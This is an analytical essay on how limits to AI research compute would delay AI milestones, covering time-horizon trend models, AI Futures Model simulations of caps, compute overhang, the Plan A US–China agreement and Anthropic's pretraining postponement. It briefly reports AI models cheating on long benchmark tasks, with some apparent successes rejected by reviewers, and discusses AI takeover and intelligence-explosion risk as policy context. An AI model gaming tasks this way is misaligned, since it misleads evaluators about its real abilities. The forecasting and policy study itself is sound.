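If *s* is constant, plotting time horizon against training computation for a family of models that share the same algorithms should give a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, although less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores.

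A single slope fitted all 30 data points with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The trend flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its largest Llama model on the same amount of text as its smallest, which wastes computation. Correcting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training computation makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

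The slope also implies that software efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2.8-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found by another method. But the 95% confidence interval for the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement is weak evidence.

The more contestable half of the model, the claim that experimental computation determines how fast algorithms improve, remains untested. Comparing AI models that use the same algorithms can show how training computation affects the time horizon, but it cannot test this claim. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

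### The forecasts, and why harder milestones slip further

The forecast of future computing power is based on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. Under these projections, R&D compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. After 2030, the forecast continues at the growth rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

If growth in computing power slows, AI that can do one-month tasks at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can do them at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than on the old trend.

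The harder milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every 7 months until the start of 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone that AI reaches before 2028 is not delayed. One two doublings away at the start of 2028 is delayed by 14 months, and one six doublings away by three and a half years. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the best models measured in 2026 at 16 hours or more at 50% reliability but only 3 to 4 hours at 80%, a gap of at least two doublings. In this example, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add 14 months or more to the delay.

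The delay also depends heavily on the shape of the trend line. When Whitfill and colleagues let *s* decline as computation grows, the fit to the Llama and Qwen data improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, but the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Thirty data points can hardly distinguish between the two curves, so there is very little evidence for choosing one delay over the other. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main results as a lower bound if returns to computation diminish, and as an upper bound if returns increase.

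### Reading the model as a legal cap

The equations are the same whatever causes R&D compute to grow more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues released a web application that calculates time horizons from any path of computing power, and a user could enter a path set by a legal limit or by a spending plan. If a law let R&D compute grow at half its usual logarithmic rate, the model would give the slowdown factor of 2 worked out above.

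Most proposed caps would instead cut R&D compute once and then let it grow with the company's stock of chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap on the share of chips used for R&D cuts R&D compute by a factor of 3.4. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the company regains its old level of R&D compute after about a year. In the long run, the cap therefore delays every later milestone in the model by about a year, however distant.

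A cap on single training runs limits C but not E. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI of about 0.95 for λ/β. At that value, experiments contribute 0.95 / 1.95, or just under half, of the growth in the time horizon, so if training computation stopped growing and experiments continued as before, the time horizon would still grow at about half its former rate.

The model is least reliable for a freeze on all R&D compute. It predicts no progress in that case, because it treats growth in the time horizon as proportional to growth in computing power. But that relationship only holds once software efficiency has settled at its long-run growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment because they estimate that, at present growth rates, half of it takes only months. The adjustment slows as the growth of computing power falls, and under a freeze it never finishes.

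The equation for software efficiency still shows roughly what would happen. Assume for illustration that β is 1 and that efficiency had been growing 3.5-fold a year. With experiments frozen, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same multiple. After four years it is 6 times as high, compared with 150 times if the earlier growth had continued. The time horizon a little more than doubles over those four years, whereas the old trend would have made it more than 100 times as long.

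When investors lose interest, a company also has less money for both chips and researchers, whereas under a legal cap it still has the money and can spend it on staff and data. If the law limits only the share of chips used for R&D, the company can also keep buying chips, building up a stock that R&D could use as soon as the cap ends. The model leaves out both effects. It also follows only one developer's computing power, so it can't show what happens when a cap binds one company but not its rivals.

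### Limits that would have applied anyway

The delay from any law that takes effect around the time of OpenAI's projected slowdown should be measured against that slower growth. If computing power is going to grow more slowly from 2028 anyway, a cap adds only the delay that comes from holding growth below that slower rate.

Physical constraints may slow growth in computing power even if investors stay enthusiastic. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to its lead time, the wait between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. Epoch based the estimate on what a company has to buy or build at each scale.

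| What the company needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

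OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to push this back to around 2035. The delay is five years, even though the increase in scale is less than a hundredfold, because investors want to see the returns from one round of building before they pay for the next, and these waits add up.

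Suppose a law forbids any company to own more than a trillion dollars' worth of computing power. On the old trend, the law would start to constrain companies in 2030. With Epoch AI's lead times, it would not constrain them until 2035, so it would not delay a milestone that arrives in 2033.

A stricter law would add some delay, but less than the old trend suggests. Epoch AI's dates imply that the stock of computing power grows about 1.5-fold a year on average. If a milestone requires ten times today's stock, a company reaches it in 2.9 years at the old trend of 2.2-fold growth, 5.7 years at 1.5-fold growth, and 8.8 years under a law that permits 1.3-fold growth. The law therefore adds 5.9 years compared with the old trend, but only 3.1 years compared with what the company could physically have built.

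The lead-time estimate is rough. The same Epoch AI essay also gives a figure of 8 months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says it could be only 4. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two is typical. The estimate also applies to a company's total stock of chips. Epoch AI thought training computation could continue to grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies moved chips from other uses to training. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption of a constant split between training and experiments would then no longer hold.

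OpenAI's spending plans have also grown since both papers appeared. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that the company's projected compute bill rose by more than 40% between February and July. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported a smaller increase in projected spending by 2030. These larger totals make a slowdown caused by lack of money look less likely, though they do not necessarily mean faster growth after 2028, which is what matters in the model.

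Physical limits look more serious. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, citing delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centres, tighter financing and slower revenue growth at AI companies (EconoTimes, *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026).

### If research labour matters

The model treats computing power for experiments as the only input to better algorithms, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a singularity begins.

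In an appendix they add labour, L, to the equation for software efficiency:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to experiments. The estimate for OpenAI gives α ≈ 0.67, so labour gets about twice the weight of compute. If the company's staff continues to grow 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of R&D compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because R&D compute still drives training and staff numbers grow slowly compared with chips.

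AI labour could grow much faster than that. If effective research labour grew tenfold a year and R&D compute 3.3-fold, the same equation implies that halving the growth of R&D compute would slow the time horizon's growth by only about a quarter.

But a cap on R&D compute would also limit the number of AI researchers a company can run. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the number of AI researchers is proportional to R&D compute multiplied by software efficiency. Labour then grows at the sum of their growth rates, and solving the equation gives growth of A ≈ 2.6 × growth of R&D compute. Progress is faster than in the original model, but its rate is again proportional to the growth of R&D compute, so halving that growth still halves the rate of progress.

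This result can fail if better software makes AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous. With these parameters, if each doubling of software efficiency multiplies effective research labour by more than about three, software progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips. A cap on chips would then still slow progress, but could not hold it to a steady rate. This threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of α and λ/β, which come from a single company.

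Recent evidence from Anthropic counts against leaving labour out of the model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the recent doubling in the company's pace of development to AI, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. The original model could still explain the speed-up if the computing power used for experiments had grown faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

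### The forecasts against measurements from 2026

The time horizon has grown faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, still gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his from 5.5 months to 4.5.

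METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A month of work is about 170 hours, so the time horizon was 3.8 doublings short of one month, or 5.1 if the true figure was 5 hours.

| Doubling time | One-month tasks at 50%, starting from 12 hours | Starting from 5 hours |
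|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | Mid-2027 | Late 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 |

Most of these dates fall before the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues expected around 2028. If AI can do one-month tasks in 2027, a slowdown in 2028 comes too late to delay that milestone, and the four-year delay in the original forecast disappears. A cap that takes effect in 2028 would also come too late.

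More distant milestones would still arrive later. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that an Automated Coder needs an 80% time horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Naam puts the 80% time horizon in early 2026 at 4 hours, which leaves nine doublings. At four months each, AI would reach the one-year horizon around spring 2029. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, the remaining four or so doublings take twice as long, which delays the milestone by about 16 months. Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder sooner, in mid-2028, based on the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI speeds up its own development.

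The faster growth also weakens the theory behind the forecast. The derivation shows that *s* is constant only if the growth rate is constant, but the doubling time has fallen from 196 days to 131 or 89. Part of this change may come from the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024. But by Lee's figures, the best time horizon then doubled every three and a half months, from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, so the easy range cannot explain all of the acceleration.

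Errors in the human task times affect the trend less than they affect individual models' time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% however those errors were treated. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of growth at a doubling time of 131 days. Cheating is another source of error. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*.

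METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Time horizons are also much shorter on real work inside AI companies. Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% reliability on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and argues that OpenAI's figure is growing much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. Growth at OpenAI looks faster at lower success rates. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. By October they also completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher share than in March on tasks half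 as long, which suggests that the time horizon on OpenAI's own research more than doubled in seven months.

The October figures imply a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours on this kind of work, which would have to double almost six times to reach a month. At METR's 131-day doubling time, it would reach a month in late 2028, and at one doubling every seven months, in early 2030. A slowdown that begins in 2028 could therefore still delay when AI can do month-long research projects at AI companies, even if it comes too late to delay when AI can do month-long benchmark tasks.

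## Simulating a cut in research computing power

The main trend model leaves out AI's own contribution to AI research, which the AI Futures Model simulates. The AI Futures Project built that model to forecast when AI milestones would arrive, and later used it to estimate how much caps on R&D compute would delay them.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows a single leading company. The company divides its computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and AI systems that write code. It also employs human researchers and programmers. The simulation then repeats a loop:

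1. As effective compute grows, AI becomes able to do a larger share of coding tasks.
2. Human and AI coders work together. One kind of coding is a poor substitute for another, so the tasks that AI can't yet do hold up the rest. Adding coders also has diminishing returns, and four times as many do only about twice as much useful work.
3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company completes. Each is of limited use without the other.
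4. The value of those experiments depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI gradually replaces the humans it surpasses.
5. Research taste multiplied by the number of experiments gives research effort, which raises software efficiency. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

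*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the simulation, divides development into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder and the second with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers and passes TED-AI on the way to superintelligence. The milestones for general abilities, including TED-AI, are much rougher than those for research.

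Progress in the third stage may accelerate or fizzle out, because better software improves AI's research taste but also uses up the easier ideas. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without extra chips. This happened in 38% of simulations with the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose for an early version.

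Nobody knows the true parameter values, so each forecaster assigns each parameter a probability distribution. The computer repeatedly draws a value from every distribution and runs the simulation, producing a distribution of dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* states that only some of its parameter values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Random draws also can't reveal mistakes in the equations. Partly for that reason, Lifland moved his median date for an Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032.

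METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. In the simpler model, the predicted date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. But the projected gain in software efficiency by 2035 ranged from a thousandfold to a hundred-millionfold.

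### The dates without a restriction

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so they can serve as the baseline for measuring the delay from a restriction. The forecasts have changed a lot during 2026.

The model originally used METR's time horizons to work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August, and expected an Automated Coder to correspond to about 20. He estimated that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Time horizons and a third method based on revenue produced similar dates. After weighing all three along with other considerations,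 the forecasters still disagreed considerably:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a SAR, a later milestone than Automated Coder, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially.

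The date when TED-AI arrives depends on how quickly AI acquires research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) splits taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold in a large training run, which a company can check quickly. The other is judging whether a higher score means a better model in real use, which is much harder to check. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, and in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

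The same cap would therefore add very different amounts of time in the two cases. If it takes effect in January 2027 and makes progress three times slower, a milestone due in June 2027 slips by ten months, and one due in February 2029 slips by more than four years.

### Why earlier models mishandle a sudden cut

A July 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Model estimated how much a company's progress would slow if it lost 90% of its R&D compute. It compared the time between two milestones in two cases. In one, the company's inputs stop growing when it reaches the first milestone. In the other, its R&D compute also falls by 90% at that point, with equal proportional cuts to experiments, AI researchers and training. The median slowdown factor was about 6, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

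This result required changing how the model counted effective compute. The original AI Futures Model, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE all multiply a company's total past training computation by its current software efficiency. That works well enough while computing power grows smoothly, but fails when it suddenly drops.

Suppose a company has done 100 units of training at an efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 100. It would normally do another 100 units this year, but a cap allows only 10. Meanwhile, its software has become twice as efficient.

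One way to put the cap into the older models is to cut the stock of past computation tenfold. The company's effective compute then drops immediately from 100 to 10, as if it had lost its best AI model. This overstates the slowdown, because the company still has that model's weights, can train it further, and can use it for research.

The alternative is to add the 10 new units to the existing stock of 100. Multiplying all 110 units by the new efficiency of 2 gives an effective compute of 220. But the company did most of that training before it had the better algorithms, and it has to do more training to benefit from them, so this method understates the slowdown. In the older models, a tenfold cut would appear to slow progress by about half or less, because software improvements account for most progress and are treated as if they also improved old training runs.

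The July analysis instead weights each unit of computation by the company's efficiency when that unit was used. The old training still counts as 100 and the new training as 20, for a total of 120. Without the cap, the total would have been 300. The company has gained 20 instead of 200, so its progress is initially ten times slower.

The AI Futures Project adopted this method for its main model in August. Lifland and colleagues report that it makes very fast takeoffs less likely in the model, because even a brilliant new algorithm takes effect only after a training run.

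The method still treats development as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes have to start from scratch, for example to use a new architecture, and that takes much longer with a tenth of the computing power. A real cut might therefore slow development somewhat more than estimated.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

Let X be effective compute, T the training computation a company performs each year, and A its software efficiency. Each year the company adds T × A to X, so its proportional rate of progress is

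g = (T × A) / X

If T falls tenfold, g immediately falls tenfold. It then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while X grows slowly. If T stays constant, the recovery ends once X grows at the same proportional rate as A.

The growth rate of software efficiency, *s*, has the same form as in the trend model, with research effort R as the input and β again setting how quickly ideas get harder to find:

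s = R / A^β

Research effort R depends on computing power with elasticity ε, so a tenfold cut in computing power divides R by 10^ε. If ε is 0.5, the company keeps about a third of its research effort.

1. Compare the two companies when they have reached the same level of capability, X. Call the slowdown factor N, so the restricted company's software is improving N times more slowly.
2. In the steady state, g equals *s*, which means that A = s × X / T. The restricted company has an *s* that is N times smaller and a T that is ten times smaller. Its software must therefore be 10 / N times as efficient as the unrestricted company's was at the same capability.
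3. Better software also means that the restricted company has already used up more of the easy ideas. Its software progress is therefore slower for two reasons, lower research effort and harder problems: N = 10^ε × (10 / N)^β.
4. Collecting the terms in N gives N^(1+β) = 10^(ε+β), and so

N = 10^((ε+β)/(1+β))

For ε = 0.5 and β = 1, the exponent is 0.75 and N is 5.6. To reach each level of capability, the restricted company needs software about 1.8 times as efficient as it otherwise would, because it does less training.

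The extreme cases make sense. If β is close to zero, ideas barely get harder to find, so the company can make up for the lost training with better software. Only the loss of research effort slows it down, and N is 10^ε, or 3.2. If β is very large, software can hardly improve further to make up for the lost training, and progress is ten times slower. Progress is also ten times slower for any β if ε is 1, because research effort then falls as much as training does.

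A cut slows progress even if ε is zero and research needs no computing power. With β = 1, N is still 3.2, because the company has to train its models on a tenth of the computation. A compute cap that also limited training would therefore still slow progress even if AI researchers could manage with few experiments.

These factors describe the steady state. Progress is ten times slower just after the cut, so the formula understates the delay to a milestone that was already close. The approximation was fairly accurate over the whole period of rapid progress. With median parameters, the simulated factor stayed between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of the capability level at the time of the cut. For a cut two years before Automated Coder, the median over all the parameter draws was closer to 5.

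### What the interval reflects

The formula shows how much the two parameters matter:

| | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| ε = 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| ε = 0.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

Most of the interval from 3.5 to 8 comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving today. That rate affects N through β. Suppose that research effort has been doubling every year. If software efficiency has also been doubling, β is about 1. If software efficiency has been growing 3.5-fold a year with the same growth in research effort, ideas must be easier to find, and β is about 0.55. With ε at 0.5, this lower β reduces the slowdown factor from 5.6 to 4.8.

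The forecasters estimated ε, the other important parameter, by asking AI researchers how much a change in experiment compute would affect their progress. The formula assumes ε stays the same over the whole tenfold range. This is roughly true in the model during rapid AI-driven progress, because AI labour is plentiful and experiments limit the pace. It is less certain today, when much of the research effort comes from people who would keep working after a cut.

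### From a tenfold cut to the proposed caps

Few proposals would cut R&D compute by exactly a factor of ten, but the same steps work for any cut. If a cap divides R&D compute by *c*, the slowdown factor is c^((ε+β)/(1+β)). The table starts from the company in Larsen and Dean's example, which uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D. The table's last column carries over the 80% interval from the tenfold cut.

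| Share left for capabilities R&D | Size of cut | Slowdown factor at ε = 0.5, β = 1 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2-fold | 2.4 | 1.9–2.9 |
| 15% | 4.3-fold | 3.0 | 2.2–3.7 |
| 10% | 6.4-fold | 4.0 | 2.7–5.3 |
| 5% | 12.8-fold | 6.8 | 4.0–10 |

The table may explain Larsen and Dean's estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add about a year. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median date for TED-AI is July 2027, six months after the cap would begin. At a third of the speed, those six months of work would take eighteen, a delay of one year. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to prepare a more durable agreement.

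Cheating would reduce the slowdown. In the full version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean argue that robust auditing could limit errors in the reported allocation to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade it. If that meant 6% of a company's total compute, a 15% cap could allow 21% in practice, and the slowdown factor would fall from 3.0 to 2.3.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project modelled a stricter rule. Once companies reach Automated Coder, they would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. They would also have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would therefore fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so auditors would not have to decide whether each experiment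 was about safety.

Some safety research would improve capabilities anyway. The group assumed this would help as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities, which brings the effective capabilities share to 10%. In the table, that assumption alone lowers the slowdown factor from 6.8 to 4.0. The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of 5%, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the rules work.

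Capabilities work could continue in other ways under the minimum compute requirement for customers. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models, or train on its customers' conversations, though the proposal would prohibit both. Even if a company had to spend all its compute on customers, it could generate data in advance, and its human researchers could keep finding ways to run models with less compute.

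### When the extra time arrives

The AI Futures Project's main complaint about its own proposal is that most of the added time comes at relatively low capability levels. This is partly because the slowdown factor is roughly constant. Suppose that a period of rapid progress would take 18 months at full speed, with four equal steps in capability taking 9, 5, 3 and 1 months. If each step takes four times as long, the slowdown adds 27 months to the first step and only 3 to the last.

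The group would prefer more of the added time to come in the last step, when it expects the greatest danger and when AI is most useful for safety research. A rule that only older models may assist AI research would shift more of the time there. But time at lower levels has an advantage if a company's security is poor, because thieves and distillers then have only weaker models to copy.

The formula also assumes a constant number of chips, but a cap on shares allows that number to grow. With a constant number, work that takes 18 months at full speed takes six years at an effective share of 10%, a delay of four and a half years. In ronbodkin's model, as in the AI Futures Project's, computing power grows about 2.8-fold a year. With that growth, the formula gives only about 2.2 years with the cap and one year without it, a delay of about a year and a quarter. This calculation is crude, but it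 suggests that a cap on shares loses most of its effect unless regulators keep tightening it or also limit the number of chips.

The AI Futures Project found that if the government imposes the minimums earlier and keeps them indefinitely, companies take longer to reach Automated Coder, but the period after that gets shorter. Growth in computing power probably also explains this. Companies that reach Automated Coder later have more chips by then, so a 5% share supports more research. Two years of growth at 2.8-fold a year would more than make up for a 6.4-fold cut.

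The group is confident that strict limits should begin around the Automated Coder milestone, but its members disagree about whether to start immediately. If governments wait, they may not recognise the milestone until companies have passed it. An early start would also give auditors practice. Later, elifland and romeo compared caps with waiting periods and judged caps similar or slightly better. They thought the difference was small enough that governments should choose whichever is more politically feasible.

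### What happens when the cap ends

All these estimates assume that the cap is still in force when the company reaches the milestone. If it ends sooner, the delay depends on how fast the company can progress afterward. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. Progress might resume at its old rate, so that a two-year pause makes every later milestone two years late. Or companies might return to the level they would have reached without the restriction as soon as it ends.

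If the developer whose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year is capped at threefold a year for two years, its effective compute grows by a factor of 9 instead of 100, which puts it about a year behind. A milestone that requires 10,000 times the original effective compute would normally take four years. If growth resumes at its old rate after the cap ends, the milestone arrives after about five years. If the developer catches up to where it would have been within six months, the milestone arrives after four years and the cap adds no delay. During those six months, the developer would make progress that normally takes about a year and a half.

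AI Impacts expects the truth to lie between the two. A full catch-up is unlikely because a company learns from each training run how to do a larger one, so it can't skip straight to the size it would have reached. A company with weaker models also attracts less investment and talent, and gets less help from AI in its research.

The equations used to simulate the tenfold cut also imply that the company would partly catch up once the restriction ended. At any given level of capability, the restricted company's software is 1.8 times as efficient as it would have been without the cut. If the company regained all its compute at once, its progress would at first be 1.8 times as fast as normal for that level, and would then slow down. Chips bought during the restriction would speed it up further.

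An overhang does damage only if someone can use it suddenly. AI Impacts points out that if a cap is permanent and impossible to evade, it doesn't matter how fast companies could go without it. A government could raise a cap gradually instead of letting it expire on a fixed date. Courts might still strike the cap down, or fear of a foreign rival might lead to its repeal.

### Plan A and its stockpile of chips

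The overhang would be largest under a long international agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan for one in *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a pause of a couple of years in frontier development. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, training then resumes, but companies must publish their algorithms and provide access to their models.

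Even with this slowdown, change could be very fast. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the economy would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The two governments would allow chip makers to supply only licensed customers, and would trace chips already in use. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If they missed 1.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, about 300,000 would be missing.

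The declared chips create a bigger problem, because the plan would hold back software from about 2030 while the number of chips kept growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that total computing power would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than one in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, and a year's progress would take less than a day.

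The last figure is very uncertain because it raises the effect of a tenfold change to the fourth power. If we apply the 80% interval from the tenfold cut, the explosion in 2040 would be between 150 and 4,000 times faster, and a year of progress would take between two hours and two and a half days. The estimate of ε was meant for a tenfold range, and nobody has shown that it holds over a range of ten thousand. Some experiments also take a minimum time, however many chips are available. The estimate for 2033 requires less extrapolation, and a year's progress in two weeks would already be alarming.

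Advances in software would accumulate too. Companies could research new algorithms and would have to publish them, but participating governments would forbid the use of the most dangerous ones. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try this.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If one country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. The aim is to remove the stockpile before anyone can use it.

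Forethought doubts that this would work in time. If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks or less, inspectors who need several days to detect a violation may be too late, and the violator could copy its new models elsewhere before losing its data centres. Even after detecting a violation, the other country might not act. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but under Plan A it would discourage a country from enforcing the agreement, since the violator would destroy the enforcing country's data centres in return.

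To stop a violator from rebuilding, the other country would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy. China would also have reason to hesitate because it would fall further behind America in computing power. Each country would keep some chips in storage beyond the other's reach, and Forethought calculates that if only those chips survived, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

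*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives no procedure for making decisions under the agreement, although it explains in detail how governments would monitor compute and threaten each other's data centres.

Forethought proposes starting with the opposite of Plan A by banning new chips and factories while letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. That would leave much less unused capacity if the agreement failed. The disadvantages are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models reasoning in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones using neuralese. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall, but argues for starting with the chip ban because it is easier to reverse. Governments can allow more chips later, but once chips have been built, governments would have to persuade the owners to destroy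 them.

The AI Futures Project also acknowledges the danger of unused compute, but considers it less important for a restriction that applies only in the United States. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so such a restriction could probably add only about a year before the government had to relax it. Chips would therefore have much less time to accumulate than in the decade of Plan A.

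## Simulating waiting periods and postponed training runs

A waiting period makes a company do its research with older AI models but, unlike a compute cap, doesn't reduce the number of chips available for that research. A postponed training run delays a single large model. Anthropic announced measures of both kinds on 30 November 2026, and within two days forecasters had used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much time the measures would add.

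### What Amodei announced and proposed

Amodei (2026) made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that companies had to slow down enough to develop AI safely. He considered a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The essay covers what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily and what he wanted the law to require.

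Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

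Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety would be exempt. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, and the postponement could last longer than six weeks.

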